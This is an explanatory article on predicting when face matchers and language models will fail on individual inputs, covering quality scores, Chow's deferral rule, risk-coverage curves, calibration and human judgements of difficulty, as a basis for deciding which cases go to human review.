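# Predicting when a particular model will fail on a given input, and using the prediction to decide what people review

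## What a per-input reliability score is and how it is tested

A per-input reliability score is a number that estimates a particular machine-learning system's chance of success on one input, or ranks that input against others by that chance. People usually judge a system by its accuracy over a large collection of inputs, which doesn't show which new inputs it will get wrong. With a per-input score, an operator can let the system decide the safer cases and pass the riskier ones to a person.

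Face recognition software at a border crossing compares a live photograph of a traveller with a reference image. If the photograph is dark or the traveller's head is turned, the software may fail to match two images of the same person. *Facial Metrics for EES (EESFM)* (Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) surveys the programs that score such photographs, as groundwork for an open-source tool for border control under the European Union's Entry/Exit System. Large language models can also fail, by giving a fluent but wrong answer to a question. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), models chose, before answering, whether to solve a question themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. Without special training, they attempted many questions they could not solve.

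The *deployed model* is the version of a model in use whose failures someone wants to predict. A software update produces a new deployed model, which may fail on different inputs. *Failure* must be defined before anyone can predict it, and the definition is not obvious for language models because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Yang and colleagues sampled five answers to every question. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one answer was right, but a multiple-choice science question only if at least three were, since a guess among a few options often succeeds.

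A *pre-answer score* is computed before the deployed model produces its output, while a *post-answer score* uses that output. *Deferral* means passing a case to a person or another system instead of acting on the deployed model's output. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) compares scoring before and after the model runs. A filter placed before the model can be used with any model and avoids running it on rejected inputs. But a filter that uses no information from the model is mostly useful for detecting novel inputs, meaning those unlike the training data. It tends to miss ambiguous inputs, which look ordinary but for which the model cannot determine the right answer. A score that uses the model's output can catch these, provided the model's confidence carries some information about its errors. A pre-answer score can still come from the model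 that would answer the question, as it does in the work of Yang and colleagues.

### How a face matcher fails

A face matcher reduces each of two images to a list of numbers and computes a *similarity score* from the two lists. If the score is at or above a fixed threshold, the matcher decides "match". Otherwise, it decides "non-match". A *false non-match* is a non-match decision on two images of the same person, and a *false match* is a match decision on images of different people. The false non-match rate is the fraction of same-person pairs that receive a non-match decision, and the false match rate is the fraction of different-person pairs that receive a match decision.

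Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, plots this trade-off in its fingerprint tests by moving the threshold across the whole range of scores. A test of quality scores can instead use a single threshold, set to give an error rate chosen in advance. For example, Ngan (2021), also of NIST, describes setting the threshold so that the lowest 2% of same-person scores fall below it.

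In biometrics, a reliability score is called a *quality score*, where "quality" means a sample's usefulness to the recognition system. Each score describes a single photograph, which limits the errors it can help predict. A false non-match often comes from something visible in one image, such as blur. A false match should come only from a resemblance between two faces, which neither photograph shows on its own. A NIST document quoted in Wayman (2021) therefore calls the prediction of false matches "less feasible" and requires quality algorithms to predict false non-matches. At a border gate, a low score is a sign that an honest traveller may be turned away, but it gives little indication that an impostor may be let through.

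### When to defer

If the chance of failure on an input were known exactly, simple arithmetic would give the rule for when to defer. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimal rule and the resulting relation between errors and rejections. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to Chow's work of 1957.

Suppose an error costs 50 and a review costs 5, in any unit, and the reviewer is always right. If the deployed model fails on this input with probability p, acting on its output costs 50p on average, while deferring to the reviewer always costs 5. The cost of deferring is lower when p exceeds 0.10, so the operator should defer above that threshold. In general, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with the cost of an error set to 1 and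 the cost of rejection set to c: reject when the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 − c. With the costs above, c is 0.10, so the operator should use the model's output without review only when its confidence is above 90%. The cost c may also vary between inputs, for example if some cases take a reviewer much longer than others.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer errs in 4% of cases, deferring costs 5 for the review plus 0.04 × 50 = 2 for the reviewer's errors, or 7 in total. The threshold rises to 7/50 = 0.14. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved the general rule for a classifier followed by one that takes more compute, which is to defer when the second classifier's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of deferring. Here the reviewer is right with probability 0.96 and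 the model with probability 1 − p. The difference, p − 0.04, must exceed 5/50 = 0.10, the review cost divided by the error cost, so the threshold is again 0.14.

This form matters most when the reviewer's error rate changes from case to case. Suppose the matcher fails on one photograph with probability 0.20 and the reviewer with probability 0.04. Acting costs 10 and deferring costs 7, so the case should go to the reviewer. On a second, much worse photograph, the matcher fails with probability 0.30 and the reviewer with probability 0.25. Acting costs 15 and deferring costs 17.5, so the case should stay with the matcher. A score that predicted only the matcher's failures, even perfectly, would send the second photograph to the reviewer before the first. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the first model's chance of success is enough for optimal deferral when it ranks inputs in the same order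 as the difference between the two deciders' chances of success. This condition holds when the reviewer's error rate is constant. It may not hold when the second decider is a specialist, good on some inputs and poor on others, or when the correct labels are themselves noisy, because then an expensive second opinion is no better than the first.

With several reviewers, the comparison includes all of them. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) leaves a case with the model when it is at least as likely to be right as the best available reviewer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds each reviewer's fee to the expected cost of that reviewer's errors before comparing.

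All of this assumes that p is correct, but in practice p is an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* points out that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Deciding whether a given score is accurate enough to use as p is harder than the arithmetic, and requires testing the score on inputs whose outcomes are already known.

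### One curve with two names

The usual test is to sort the inputs by score, move a cut-off through the list, and record two numbers at each position. *Coverage* is the share of cases the deployed model is allowed to decide itself, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) formally defines selective risk as the expected loss on accepted inputs divided by the probability of acceptance. If the score works, selective risk falls as coverage shrinks. An operator who can tolerate an error rate of 1% looks for the largest coverage that keeps selective risk below 1%, and some methods provide a statistical guarantee for that choice.

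Biometrics researchers plot the risk-coverage curve with its horizontal axis reversed and call it the *error-versus-discard curve*. It starts with every comparison included, removes those with the lowest quality, and plots the error rate among the rest against the fraction removed. The fraction removed is one minus coverage, and the error rate among the rest is selective risk, with false non-matches as the errors.

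In the biometric version, a comparison involves two images and so has two quality scores. Grother (2006), in an early recipe for the method, takes the lower score, which makes sense because discarding either image removes the pair. The curve for false non-matches uses only same-person pairs, so its error rate covers genuine travellers but not impostors.

*FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, a set of NIST slides by Yang (2025), illustrates the procedure with eight probes. A probe is a new photograph that the matcher compares with a stored reference. One column lists quality scores from 97 down to 27, and another lists similarity scores with the match decisions. I pair them by reading across the rows, and Ngan shows the same example with both columns in the same order. Five probes match, with similarities from 0.81 to 0.97, and three fail, at 0.72, 0.60 and 0.57, so the threshold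 must be above 0.72 and no higher than 0.81. The table removes the probes one at a time, starting with the lowest quality. Its last column shows the results if the three failures were removed first.

| Probes removed | Last probe removed | Failures among the rest | Failures if the true failures went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 of 8 (0.375) | 3 of 8 (0.375) |
| 1 | quality 27, similarity 0.57, non-match | 2 of 7 (0.286) | 2 of 7 (0.286) |
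| 2 | quality 29, similarity 0.90, match | 2 of 6 (0.333) | 1 of 6 (0.167) |
| 3 | quality 32, similarity 0.72, non-match | 1 of 5 (0.200) | 0 of 5 |
| 4 | quality 57, similarity 0.81, match | 1 of 4 (0.250) | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | quality 68, similarity 0.85, match | 1 of 3 (0.333) | 0 of 3 |
| 6 | quality 74, similarity 0.60, non-match | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 7 | quality 94, similarity 0.91, match | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

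The first removal lowers the error rate. The second raises it by discarding a probe that the matcher handled correctly. After the third, the only failure left is the probe with quality 74, which stays in the set until almost all the others are gone. Meanwhile, the error rate climbs from one in five to one in three because the removals discard correctly matched probes, even though the matcher makes no new mistakes.

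The curve can rise only because errors are divided by the number of comparisons that remain. Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2023) point out in *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms* that one could instead divide by the original total. After three removals, this gives an error rate of one in eight instead of one in five, and the curve can never rise. They prefer to divide by the remaining comparisons because a discarded photograph never reaches the matcher.

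### Ranking and calibration

A score can be good in two ways. Its *ranking* is good when failures get lower scores than successes. Its *calibration* is good when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that one in five of the inputs with a stated 20% chance of failure does fail. The risk-coverage curve measures only ranking. Doubling every score, for example, doesn't change the order of the inputs, so the curve stays the same.

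Suppose the deployed model fails on 20 of 100 inputs. Score A gives every input a 0.20 chance of failure, so it is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank the inputs. Score B gives 0.02 to each of the 80 successes and 0.04 to each of the 20 failures. It ranks the inputs perfectly but is very poorly calibrated, since every input at 0.04 fails. With Chow's threshold of 0.10, the costs from before and a reviewer who makes no mistakes, score A sends all 100 inputs to review, at a cost of 500. Score B sends none, and the 20 errors cost 1,000. If the operator instead has time for exactly 20 reviews and takes the riskiest inputs first, using score B finds all 20 failures, for a total cost of 100. With score A, the operator has to pick at random and finds four failures on average, for an average total cost of 900.

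Setting a threshold from costs therefore requires calibrated probabilities, while filling a fixed review capacity requires only a ranking. Score B is also easier to repair than score A. Anyone with a sample of known outcomes can relabel B's 0.04 as 1 and its 0.02 as 0, but relabelling can't fix A, which gives all inputs the same value.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out that any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves the set of accepted inputs unchanged at every coverage, so selective risk doesn't change either. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It can change the order slightly, but in their experiments on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, it improved calibration and barely changed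 the accuracy-coverage curve. Averaging five separately trained networks reorders the inputs, and it brought the largest gains. Recalibrating by sorting scores into a few bins even does harm, because it creates ties and the choice among tied inputs is then effectively random.

A language model can delegate about the right share of questions but choose poorly which ones to delegate. One of the models that Yang and colleagues trained chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics questions itself, and by their test it could solve 81.8%. Although these rates nearly match, only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, and a rule that never delegated would have been right 81.8% of the time. A quick check of averages would have been misleading here, because agreement in the overall rate is a much weaker property than full calibration.

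### The oracle and the area under the curve

The lowest possible curve comes from an *oracle score*, which uses the true outcomes to remove every failure before any success, as in the last column of the table. For a model with accuracy a, the oracle's selective risk is zero up to coverage a, and 1 − a/c at any higher coverage c. Accuracy on the eight probes is 5/8, so at a coverage of 6/8 the formula gives 1 − 5/6, or 1/6, which matches the table.

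Biometric plots often show a straight line instead, which falls by one percentage point of error for every percent of inputs discarded. Schlett and colleagues note that this line is a lower limit and that real curves, even ideal ones, can lie above it. With the eight probes, the line is at 0.25 after one removal, while the oracle's error is 0.286. The gap is smaller when the starting error is small, as it normally is in face recognition.

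We should not expect any real score to match the oracle. Suppose a language model has a 20% chance of answering each question in a set wrongly, purely because of randomness in how it generates text. Even a pre-answer score based on complete information about the questions and the model would have a flat curve at 20%, while the oracle's curve would drop to zero at 80% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between a score and the oracle into several parts, including wrong ordering, unpredictable noise, a model too weak for its task, and the randomness of a small test set. A large gap is therefore weak evidence against a score until someone has estimated how much of it comes from noise.

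To compare many scores, researchers often reduce each curve to one number, usually the area under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this area as the average of the selective risks at evenly spaced coverages. For the eight probes in NIST's example, the average is 0.222. The oracle's is 0.103, and a random order gives 0.375, the starting error, at every coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, subtracts the oracle's area from the score's area and divides by the difference between the random and oracle areas. The result is 0 for a perfect score, 1 for one no better than random, and 0.44 for the eight probes.

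The average gives much more weight to failures on the most trusted inputs, because they are included at more coverages and, at low coverage, are among very few cases. With eight inputs, a failure in the most trusted position adds almost 22 times as much to the area as a failure in the least trusted one. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. A method with lower accuracy and poorer ranking got a better area than its rival, because a few of the rival's 446 failures were at the very top of its list. The images there were mostly ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Their alternative measure averages the rate of undetected failures over all coverages, always dividing by the original total. Schlett and colleagues advise against using that denominator for the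 curve itself. With eight inputs, the alternative reduces the ratio from 22 to 8. The change altered the top three of 13 scoring methods on five of six datasets.

Sometimes the choice of summary does not matter. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models of equal accuracy, one model's risk-coverage curve is lower throughout exactly when its ROC curve, a standard plot of how well a score separates two groups, is higher throughout. Summaries can disagree when the curves cross, because each score is then better at some coverages.

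Biometrics researchers mostly avoid the top of the list by measuring only a *partial area* under the curve, for instance over the first 20% of discards. Schlett and colleagues consider anything beyond about 30% unrealistic, and say that a system that discarded a fifth of its photographs would hardly count as a success. They also show that when few comparisons remain, at the far end of the full curve, each failure counts for so much that the error rate can "explode".

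Cutting the range short creates a different problem, because the result then depends on two settings that the evaluator picks, the discard limit and the starting error. The starting error follows from the matcher's threshold. If the threshold for the eight probes is lowered to 0.58, only the probe with similarity 0.57 fails. That probe also has the lowest quality, so the same quality scores that gave a mediocre result before now give a perfect one.

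Schlett and colleagues tested how much these settings matter by ranking five face-quality programs under 200 combinations of starting error (1% to 10%) and discard limit (1% to 20%). On one set of low-resolution faces, PCNet came first under one combination and last under another. The rankings were least stable at low discard limits. They were also unstable on artificial data, where the true order of the programs was known, and higher limits brought them closer to that order and made the starting error matter less. Schlett and colleagues advise using the highest discard limit that still makes operational sense.

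They found that rounding also caused trouble. An international standard requires quality scores to be whole numbers from 0 to 100, so rounding can give the same number to images that the quality programs scored differently. In a test on a collection of web photographs, the boundaries between the numbers were first fitted to that same collection, so that each number covered about equally many images. Rounding then shifted the curves by an average of 2% of the area under them, over the first 30% of discards. When the boundaries came from a different collection, the shift was 40%.

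For an operator with a real review desk, most of these choices have already been made. The matcher's threshold is already in use, and the number of reviewers determines the coverage, which is the share of cases decided without review. The operator needs to know the selective risk, which is the error rate among those cases, at that threshold and coverage. It should be measured on enough cases that a handful of failures would not noticeably change it.

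## Judging an input by how it looks to people

The simplest way to get a reliability score is to have a person look at the input. *Perceived quality* means how good an input looks to people. Researchers usually measure it by averaging ratings or by asking which of two inputs looks better. It can serve as a reliability score if the inputs that look bad to people are also the ones the model gets wrong.

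People can judge the quality of an input without access to the deployed model. A border agency can have photographs scored before it buys a face-matching system, and keep the same scores when it changes supplier. People are also experts at recognising faces, which they do every day, while most have no such expertise with fingerprints or irises.

People can usually explain a low rating, too. If the problem is blur or a turned head, an officer can ask the traveller to stand still or face the camera, and take another picture. Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020) therefore prefer scores that report separate, understandable factors, such as head angle, for taking official photographs. Their survey, *Face Image Quality Assessment*, covers more than 60 publications. With surveillance video, nobody can ask for a second shot, so an explanation doesn't help at the moment of capture.

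The faults are often simple. NIST (2008) noted that a significant portion of the photographs taken at US ports of entry were unusable for automatic recognition, even though a usable picture needs only a working camera and a subject who is well lit, in focus and facing the camera. According to the notice for NIST's *Biometric Quality Workshop I* (2006), scoring a live sample is mainly used to prompt a new capture.

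A retake also costs little, which changes when it is worth deferring. Suppose an error costs 50, as before, and a new photograph costs 1. The new photograph is worth taking if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 1/50, or two percentage points. The officer therefore needs to know whether a second picture would be better than the first. A visible defect is good evidence that it would be, but the officer can't tell what to correct from a low score with no stated cause.

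### From opinions to scores

A *mean opinion score* is the average of the ratings that a group of people give one image. In *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected such scores for 5,004 faces captured by surveillance cameras indoors, outdoors and through car windows. They recruited 100 people and had 25 of them rate each image from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), with separate ratings for noise, sharpness, colour, contrast, fidelity and overall quality. They included images with known ratings and repeated others to catch careless raters, then removed outlying ratings and averaged the rest.

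Before starting, each rater practised on 20 images until their ratings had a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with experts' ratings. Rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The practice makes the scores more consistent, but also makes them partly reflect what the experts consider a good image.

Separate marks help an operator see why an image's overall score is low. A weighted sum of the five specific marks explained 98% of the variation in overall quality, with the largest weights on sharpness and fidelity. Fidelity here means whether the face looks authentic, which matters because the cameras' built-in enhancement software sometimes adds false facial detail. The raters saw one image at a time, so they could notice an unnatural face but not a natural-looking one that no longer resembled the person.

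People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. In a *pairwise comparison*, a person avoids the scale by choosing the better of two images. For *Automatic Face Image Quality Prediction*, Best-Rowden and Jain (2017) paid 194 online workers five dollars each to compare random pairs of faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 photographs taken under uncontrolled conditions. Collecting the comparisons cost less than $1,000 and took less than a day.

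Each worker compared 974 random pairs, which covered only a small part of the collection. Best-Rowden and Jain estimated the remaining ratings by *matrix completion*. They arranged the ratings in a table with one row per worker and one column per photograph, then filled in the missing entries by assuming that a few shared patterns of preference explain most of the table. Each photograph's final score was the median of its 194 ratings.

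The average rank correlation between two workers' ratings was only 0.37, although some of the disagreement may come from how the ratings were estimated, since no worker saw more than about 2,000 of the photographs. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, the average ratings of two separate panels of 194 such workers would still correlate at about 0.99, but one worker's ratings would correlate at only about 0.61 with the average of a large panel. An officer's quick look at a photograph is therefore a rough substitute for the panel scores in these studies.

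A panel can't rate every traveller, so developers train software to predict the ratings from the image. Jiang and colleagues' program takes about 11 milliseconds per image, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the overall ratings of images it was not trained on. When they trained the same program on ratings of internet portraits, the correlation on surveillance faces fell to about 0.6, so a new kind of camera or setting may require new ratings.

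### Do the ratings predict recognition errors?

A panel can agree perfectly about which photographs look good and still be wrong about which ones a matcher will fail on. Best-Rowden and Jain tested this with two commercial matchers and one research neural network. For comparison, they also used each matcher to calculate a second quality score. They took a photograph's similarity to a good reference picture of the same person, subtracted its average similarity to pictures of other people, and divided by the standard deviation of its similarities to those other people. A high score means that the photograph's similarity to the right person is well above its usual similarity to others.

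Best-Rowden and Jain set each matcher's threshold so that it failed on 20% of same-person comparisons (a false non-match rate of 20%), then discarded photographs, starting with the worst. Discarding by human rating lowered the false non-match rate for all three matchers. Discarding by the matcher-derived score lowered it far more, as they expected, because they had calculated that score from the same similarities that determine the errors. The score is therefore close to an oracle, and the large gap is only weak evidence against human judgement.

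A fairer test is to predict both scores from the image alone. Best-Rowden and Jain trained the same type of model on each, using the same image features. The predicted human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.585 with the actual ratings. For the matcher-derived scores, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.56, depending on the matcher. The two kinds of predicted score worked about equally well for choosing which photographs to discard. Removing the worst 5% lowered the false non-match rate by about two percentage points, and neither kind came near the oracle.

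The matcher-derived score is more closely tied to errors than human ratings are, but it is harder to predict, and in this experiment the two effects roughly cancelled out. Best-Rowden and Jain say it is harder to predict because each matcher has its own quirks and because a similarity score depends on two photographs, while the quality score has to describe only one.

Human ratings did better in a second experiment, on a harder collection with several images of each person. This experiment used the predicted score to choose which images to use, and fixed the false match rate at 1%. Choosing by predicted human rating lowered the false non-match rate from 42.0% to 28.5% for one commercial matcher and from 47.7% to 31.5% for the neural network. Choosing by predicted matcher score also worked well for the commercial matcher, but much less well for the network. These results are from 2017, and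 the matchers were much weaker than current ones.

Two small studies from 2006 reached opposite conclusions. In *Human vs. Automatic Measurement of Biometric Sample Quality*, Adler and Dembinsky (2006) asked eight engineering students and researchers to rate the quality of 98 mugshots of 29 people. Adler and Dembinsky also calculated each mugshot's quality for six recognition algorithms. They treated the similarity of two photographs as the product of their qualities, then solved for the qualities that fitted best. The average correlation was 0.613 between people and 0.534 between algorithms, but only 0.234 between people and algorithms.

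Hsu, Shah and Martin (2006), in *Quality Assessment of Facial Images*, reported the opposite. They combined several image measurements into a score that was consistent with human perception and also correlated with the similarity scores a commercial matcher gave to images of the same person. However, according to Best-Rowden and Jain, the human judgements came from only two people.

The choice of photographs may explain part of the conflict with the 2017 result. Adler and Dembinsky's mugshots were all frontal, so they lacked one of the most obvious defects, a turned head, while LFW contains a much wider range of visible faults. But the algorithms in the mugshot study agreed with each other fairly well, which suggests that the photographs differed in ways that affected recognition but that people did not notice or did not consider important.

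In the same study, people preferred sharp, well-focused iris images, although iris recognition algorithms are not very sensitive to sharpness. The correlation between human ratings and the algorithm's quality values was only 0.175. *Patch-based Probabilistic Image Quality Assessment* (2013) objects more generally that people may not know which characteristics work best for automatic recognition.

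### General image metrics on faces

*A Deep Insight into Measuring Face Image Utility* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared 25 quality metrics on three face recognition systems (ArcFace, SphereFace and FaceNet). Ten were general image metrics designed to match human perception. BRISQUE, for example, measures how far an image's statistics depart from those of natural photographs, and learns from human ratings how much those departures matter. Six were utility scores, which estimate how well a face image supports correct automated recognition. Most of the others were simple measurements, such as brightness or the distance between the eyes in pixels.

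The most informative results are for VGGFace2, a collection of faces in widely varying conditions. Fu and colleagues set each matcher's threshold to a false match rate of 0.1%, which the European border agency Frontex recommends for border control. The table gives the false non-match rate among the images left after discarding the worst 20% or 40%.

| Matcher | Discarded | Best utility score | Best perceptual metric | Distance between the eyes |
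|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 20% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| ArcFace | 40% | 5.9% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| SphereFace | 20% | 20.4% | 30.7% | 28.4% |
| SphereFace | 40% | 10.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% |
| FaceNet | 20% | 13.7% | 20.6% | 19.4% |
| FaceNet | 40% | 8.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% |

The utility scores were better in every row, but the size of the gap depends on the matcher. With ArcFace, the most accurate of the three, the gap is only about one percentage point. With SphereFace, raising the share discarded from 20% to 40% nearly halved the error rate under the best utility score, but lowered it by only about an eighth under the best perceptual metric. For SphereFace and FaceNet, the distance between the eyes was more useful than any of the ten perceptual metrics. That measurement is less dependable elsewhere, because it relies on the images not having been resized. On LFW with ArcFace, average brightness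 did much better than eye distance.

The perceptual metrics were still useful. Fu and colleagues compared the tenth of the images at one end of each metric's ranking. The most similar pair of a perceptual metric and a utility score shared 44% of these images, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Many of the images that look best or worst are also among the most or least useful for recognition.

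This comparison does not isolate the effect of human judgement, because the utility scores were built specifically for face recognition, while the perceptual metrics were built for photographs of any kind. When Fu and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced the scores, they found that the background affected some of the perceptual metrics. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the perceptual metrics were not specialised for faces. A metric trained on human ratings of faces, like the one Best-Rowden and Jain built, might come closer to the utility scores.

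The 2026 surveillance dataset has such ratings, and Jiang and colleagues used it to compare the two ideas of quality. The best face-specific perceptual metric had a rank correlation of 0.94 with people's overall ratings. Two utility scores, SER-FIQ and SDD-FIQA, had correlations of 0.47 and 0.59, even though the researchers had retrained SDD-FIQA on the human ratings. Jiang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to modern recognition systems, which can often cope with distortions that people dislike.

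They treat this as a shortcoming of the utility scores, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict what people think of an image. If the aim is to predict failures, the shortcoming could equally be in the human ratings. The study did not measure recognition errors, so its data can't show which kind of score predicts failures better. The data do show that the two kinds of score often disagree about surveillance images, so an operator would send different cases to review depending on which one they used.

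### What people expect of a language model

People tend to expect a language model to answer a question correctly if the question looks easy. This expectation is the counterpart of perceived quality in images, which people judge by signs such as blur or bad lighting. Both are appealing because anyone can make either judgment without access to the model.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested how well expected difficulty predicts errors. They tested 32 models in addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and transformations of text such as reformatting a schedule. They surveyed people on how hard the tasks were, and for each kind of task chose a simple measure that tracked the answers, such as the number of carried digits for addition or the number of letters for anagrams. They then converted each measure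 to a common scale, the percentage of people expected to fail. This score can be calculated before the model answers and uses no information from the model.

The score worked as a ranking, since correct answers became less frequent as expected difficulty rose, with high correlations in nearly every case. But users still had to check answers at almost every level of difficulty. No model in the LLaMA family reached 60% correct even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 was more accurate than its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. Its nearly perfect results on easier science questions were the main exception.

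People were also poor at catching the errors afterwards. In a second survey, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, though rarely on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. They could tell that a question was hard and still accept a wrong answer to it. The newer models made this worse by more often giving a plausible wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The participants were mostly not experts, and the models date from 2020 to 2023, so the error rates do not apply to current systems.

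People also form expectations from experience with a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples across 79 tasks.

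For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. BERT, a small language model, could predict when they did. Given one case where the estimate changed and one where it did not, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time. Its predictions also suggest that a wrong answer changes people's estimates more often than a right one.

A more capable model can do worse in practice because of how people generalise from what they have seen it do. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can do arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus uses it only for arithmetic and gets no errors, while a user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics and get wrong answers to single-variable questions.

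To measure this effect, Vafa and colleagues used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight models. A model scores higher when people have high expectations for the questions it gets right and low expectations for the questions it gets wrong. The weight on the second part is adjustable, and each weight corresponds to a user who relies on the model only above a certain confidence threshold. At a 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. At a 99% threshold, it had the worst, 0.379, and the small model Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

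The reversal at the strict end rests on a difference of 0.013, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order of the models there is uncertain. The level of the scores is more informative. With a 99% threshold, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, so the measure nearly equals people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. It was between 0.379 and 0.392 for all eight models, which means that people would have given these questions, on average, a little over a 60% chance of success.

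People also misjudge a model's reliability when they can see its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, participants read a model's answer with its explanation and judged how likely the answer was to be right. Their confidence was much less well calibrated than the model's own, mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy. In UC Irvine's account of the work (2025), Steyvers also describes a "discrimination gap" in how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. Users therefore have trouble with ranking as well as calibration. Explanations that conveyed the model's uncertainty helped with both.

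The model's own confidence is a better guide than how an input looks to people, but it is still imperfect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that their confidence was higher than their accuracy on average, especially on hard tasks.

### Better inputs and unexpected failures

Perceived quality is most useful while the input can still be changed. At a border gate or a passport office, a photograph can be retaken within seconds if a metric detects blur, bad lighting or a turned head. Deciding to retake it does not require an accurate estimate of the matcher's error rate. Users of language models have fewer such opportunities. Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a question could change whether the answer was right, but a user has no visible defect to correct and may not know which wording is better.

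Sending a bad-looking input to a reviewer is less clearly a good idea. A photograph that looks bad to people may also be hard for them to identify, so the reviewer's error rate may be highest on the photographs sent for review because they look bad. For this reason, the worse of the two photographs in the earlier example should have stayed with the matcher. How often this happens depends on the task. Best-Rowden and Jain cite work from 2016 in which people outperformed the automated systems of the time on very poor face images.

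The main weakness of this approach is that it misses failures nobody expects. If an operator reviews only the inputs that look difficult, the remaining failures are all on inputs that looked fine, such as a clear photograph that the matcher handles badly or an easy question that the language model gets wrong. Moving the cut-off catches these failures only by sending many ordinary cases to review. To find them efficiently, the operator needs a score that uses information about how the deployed model behaves.

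## Judging an input by its use to the recognition system

Under ISO/IEC 29794-1, the international standard on biometric sample quality, a quality score should express a sample's *utility*, the degree to which the sample supports correct recognition by an automated system. Henniger, Fu and Kurz (2024), in *Utility-based performance evaluation of biometric sample quality measures*, explain that utility depends in part on two other properties. *Fidelity* is how faithfully the sample reproduces its source, and *character* is how distinctive the features of that source are. (The raters in the surveillance study by Jiang and colleagues used "fidelity" differently, for whether a face looked authentic.)

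A sharp scan of a worn fingertip has high fidelity but poor character, because the finger has few clear ridges left. It may cause a false non-match, and so may a smudged scan of a finger with clear ridges, which has good character but low fidelity. Neither property alone is therefore enough to predict errors. The main argument for using utility is that it is tied to errors by definition. But nobody can observe a new photograph's utility until a matcher has compared it with something, so a score computed from the photograph alone only predicts its utility.

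Utility also depends on the reference image. A photograph may be more useful when compared with a frontal passport picture than with a snapshot, and it becomes less useful the more years separate the two pictures. Henniger and colleagues note that the time elapsed can't be determined from a single sample, so quality scores don't account for ageing. Some false non-matches therefore can't be predicted by any score for a single image.

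### Measuring utility after the comparisons

The standard does not specify how to turn utility into a number. Henniger and colleagues start from a matcher's similarity scores on a collection with several images of each person. For one image, let m be its mean similarity to other images of the same person, and n its mean similarity to images of other people. Let s be the standard deviation of all the same-person scores in the collection, and t the standard deviation of all the different-person scores. The utility of the image is

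u = (m − n) / √(s² + t²)

Suppose s is 0.09 and t is 0.08, so the divisor is about 0.12. A clear frontal photograph with means of 0.62 and 0.05 has a utility of 0.57/0.12, or 4.7. A dark photograph of a turned head, with means of 0.21 and 0.08, has a utility of 1.1. The divisor is the same for every image in the collection, so it does not affect their order, but it makes utilities comparable across matchers with different similarity scales. The matcher-derived score of Best-Rowden and Jain was similar, but its divisor was the spread of each photograph's own scores.

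The standard requires scores from 0 to 100, so Henniger and colleagues convert u with an S-shaped curve. An image that matches other photos of the same person no better than photos of strangers gets 25. They assign 50 to the lowest utility among images whose same-person scores are all higher than every different-person score in the collection. If that utility were 3.0, the two photographs above would get 65 and 33. The scores are not calibrated probabilities, so an operator can't compare them with a threshold calculated from costs.

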